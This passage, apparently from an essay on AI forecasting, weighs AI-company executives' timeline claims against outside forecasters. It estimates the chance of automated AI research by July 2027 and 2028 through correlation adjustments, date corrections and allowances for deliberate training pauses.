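where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. With n at 5 and r at 0.7, it gives 5/3.8. Adding more executives would hardly help, because the result can never rise above 1/r, here about 1.4.

The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the forecaster takes a plain average. The second assumption is certainly false here, because Amodei and Clark see the same unreleased models, so their forecasts must be more correlated with each other than with Musk's. The formula also ignores bias. If all five sources are two years too early on average, the formula still counts them as 1.3 sources, and their average stays two years too early unless the forecaster corrects the date.

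Nobody has measured the 0.7 correlation, and the executives' records are far too short to estimate it. At a correlation of 0.3, the five executives would be worth 2.3 independent sources, and at 0.9, 1.1. So about the most anyone can say is that they are worth between one and two and a half sources, which is still well below five.

Outside forecasters are not independent either. The ones who follow AI most closely comment on each other's drafts. Greenblatt thanked Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for help with his post on Anthropic, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Paul Christiano, who was among the most alarmed in November, now sits on OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones, so he should not be counted as an outsider. Most of these forecasters also changed their forecasts in the same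 week because of the same METR report.

Suppose a forecaster has three outside views with a correlation of 0.5, which are worth 1.5 independent sources. The five executives would get 63% of the total weight if each person counted equally, but they get 47% if the forecaster counts effective independent sources. That is before any deduction for incentives or past errors, so about half the weight is the most they could reasonably get.

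### Matching the definitions

Combining forecasts only makes sense if they are about the same event. The easiest event to match is Greenblatt's minimum test, that AI can do AI research with virtually no human help by 1 July 2027.

The AI Futures Project has the closest forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones and rely only on the best people in the world. All of them now think it will probably arrive during 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. They also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Greenblatt places powerful AI somewhat above the superhuman researcher, so powerful AI falls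 between those two milestones. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and the resulting dates differ by more than a year. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the staff's reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. Their existing model, restricted to simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR estimated, gives a median of February 2027.

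The February date deserves the least trust. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, so the median comes from a small and unusual fraction of its simulated futures. In a typical future from that fraction, AI already had the research judgement of a middling human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic. The group suspects that the model itself needs changing but could not yet say how. A 30% chance by 1 July 2027 is a fair reading of the whole set.

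thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Most of that must belong to the second half of the year, so about 15% by 1 July seems right.

The probability that slower forecasters would give is harder to estimate. Metaculus's AGI question requires robotic skills, so its date can't be used directly. The Forecasting Research Institute says its expert panel has leaned slow. A forecaster who took both seriously and adjusted for the definitions might arrive at about 3%. That number is an assumption, but using 1% or 6% instead gives nearly the same results below.

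The average of 30%, 15% and 3% is 16%.

### Turning Anthropic's date into a probability

The first of two steps in adjusting the executive estimate is to correct its date. Greenblatt reads Anthropic as having given even odds of powerful AI within 24 months of March 2025. Amodei's forecast about code gives a rough shrunk delay ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying the 24 months by that ratio gives about 38 months, which moves the even-odds point from March 2027 to May 2028.

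The second step allows for the time that has already passed. If the monthly chance of arrival has been rising steadily since March 2025, then

chance of no arrival by month t = 0.5^((t/m)²)

where m is the month with even odds. By December 2026, 21 months had passed, and on 1 July 2027 it will be 28. With m at 38, the chance of no arrival falls from 0.81 to 0.69 between those two dates, so the chance of an arrival in between, given none so far, is about 15%. Taking Anthropic at its word, with m at 24, gives 34%.

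Clark's 30% offers a check. If he meant by the end of 2027 and his monthly chance is constant, his estimate implies about a 12% chance in the seven months to July. The corrected version of the company's old claim is therefore near this 2026 estimate from one of its founders, while the literal version is nearly three times as high.

The table gives the combined probability for three different weights on the executives.

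| Weight on executives | Literal claim (34%) with all outsiders (16%) | Corrected claim (15%) with all outsiders (16%) | Corrected claim with slow outsiders only (3%) | Corrected claim with AI Futures Project only (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 16% | 4% | 29% |
| 30% | 21% | 16% | 7% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 16% | 9% | 23% |

Once the forecaster has corrected the date, the weight on executives makes no difference, because the corrected claim happens to agree with the outside average. Without the correction, the weight matters somewhat. The choice of outside forecasters matters by far the most. At a 10% weight on executives, the estimate is 4% with the slow forecasters alone and 29% with the AI Futures Project alone. For this claim, it is more useful to ask whether the AI Futures Project read the METR report correctly than whether to believe Amodei.

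All these numbers are for automated AI research, which is easier to achieve than powerful AI. Greenblatt had worked out that if 2026 followed the fast path through June, he would put 20% on full automation of AI research by early 2027 and 15% on powerful AI. Applying the same ratio to 16% gives 12% for powerful AI. That is twice the 6% he gave in late 2025 and about a quarter of the 50% he attributed to Anthropic. Without the AI Futures Project, the outside average would be 9%, so a good part of the increase depends on one heavily redacted report.

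### Allowing for pauses

The calculation so far does not account for deliberate slowdowns. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks in 2026, and OpenAI also paused training that year. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow its work until safety measures catch up. Anthropic's March 2025 claim made no allowance for a deliberate slowdown, since few people then expected the company itself to want one.

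If powerful AI fails to arrive by July 2027 after a real slowdown, the miss is weaker evidence about Anthropic's forecasting skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster's claim had a 50% chance of coming true, an overconfident forecaster's had a 10% chance, and a slowdown halves both. Without the slowdown, a miss is 1.8 times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident, as before, and someone who started with even odds ends up 64% confident that the forecaster is overconfident. With the slowdown, the ratio is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, and the confidence is 56%.

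But a pause should excuse only as much delay as it caused. The simplest rule is to add its length to the deadline, so a six-week pause would move Greenblatt's test from the start of July to the middle of August 2027. If powerful AI still doesn't exist a year after that, the pause doesn't explain why. Companies also have an incentive to describe a training run that went badly as a pause. Outsiders can check this only if the company announced the pause and its planned dates beforehand, which Anthropic did not do.

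Forecasters can avoid the argument by stating the condition in advance, as Lifland and colleagues did. Anyone who needs one overall number can then factor in the chance of a slowdown. If that chance is 25% by July 2027, and a slowdown would halve the probability of automated AI research, a 16% forecast that assumes no slowdown becomes 14%.

A warning can also prove wrong because people act on it. Lifland and colleagues published their dates with a call for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies listened, 2027 would pass without the predicted events, and the forecast would look like another miss.

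### Claims dated 2028 to 2030

The same steps give a different result for later dates. Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. That date was about 31 months away when he spoke. Dividing 31 months by the delay ratio of 1.6 gives about 20 months, or roughly the end of 2027, and he gave a 30% chance by then. The corrected estimate for the end of 2028 is therefore 30%, half of what he said.

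Outside forecasts for the end of 2028 are higher than that. If there is no slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by then, which sounds like an 80% forecast. The AI Futures Project's methods all give dates before the end of 2028, so 80% seems fair for the project too. If the slow forecasters are at 8%, the average of the three is 56%.

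Taking Clark's claim literally gives a combined estimate of 56% if executives get 10% of the weight and 58% if they get half. Correcting the date lowers those estimates to 53% and 43%. The correction brought the executives' estimate for mid-2027 into line with the outsiders', but it puts their estimate for 2028 well below the outsiders'.

There is reason to doubt the correction, because its ratio of 1.6 comes from a forecast that a different person at Anthropic made in early 2025. Since then, some executives have also underestimated the pace of progress, and independent forecasters have moved to dates earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 and Hassabis's range. For dates given in 2026, a forecaster should probably shrink the ratio further towards 1.

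Slowdowns matter more over a longer period. If there is an even chance of a serious one before the end of 2028, and it would halve the probability, the combined figure at a 30% weight falls from 48% to 36%. By 2030, whether governments and companies choose to slow down could matter more than what executives know about their unreleased models, since that knowledge gives them only a few months' lead.

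Claims about later dates also leave time to set tests in advance. Greenblatt wrote that his doubts about early 2027 mostly apply to OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as well, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the company's dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". On the fast path, AI usually completed day-long engineering tasks eleven months before it could fully automate AI research, and two-week tasks eight months before. For a March 2028 goal, those milestones would fall in April and July 2027. OpenAI already publishes how often its agents finish tasks of different lengths. If its agents still fail at most two-week tasks in July 2027, the company will need faster progress than the fast path allowed to meet its goal, unless that goal is something less than full automation.
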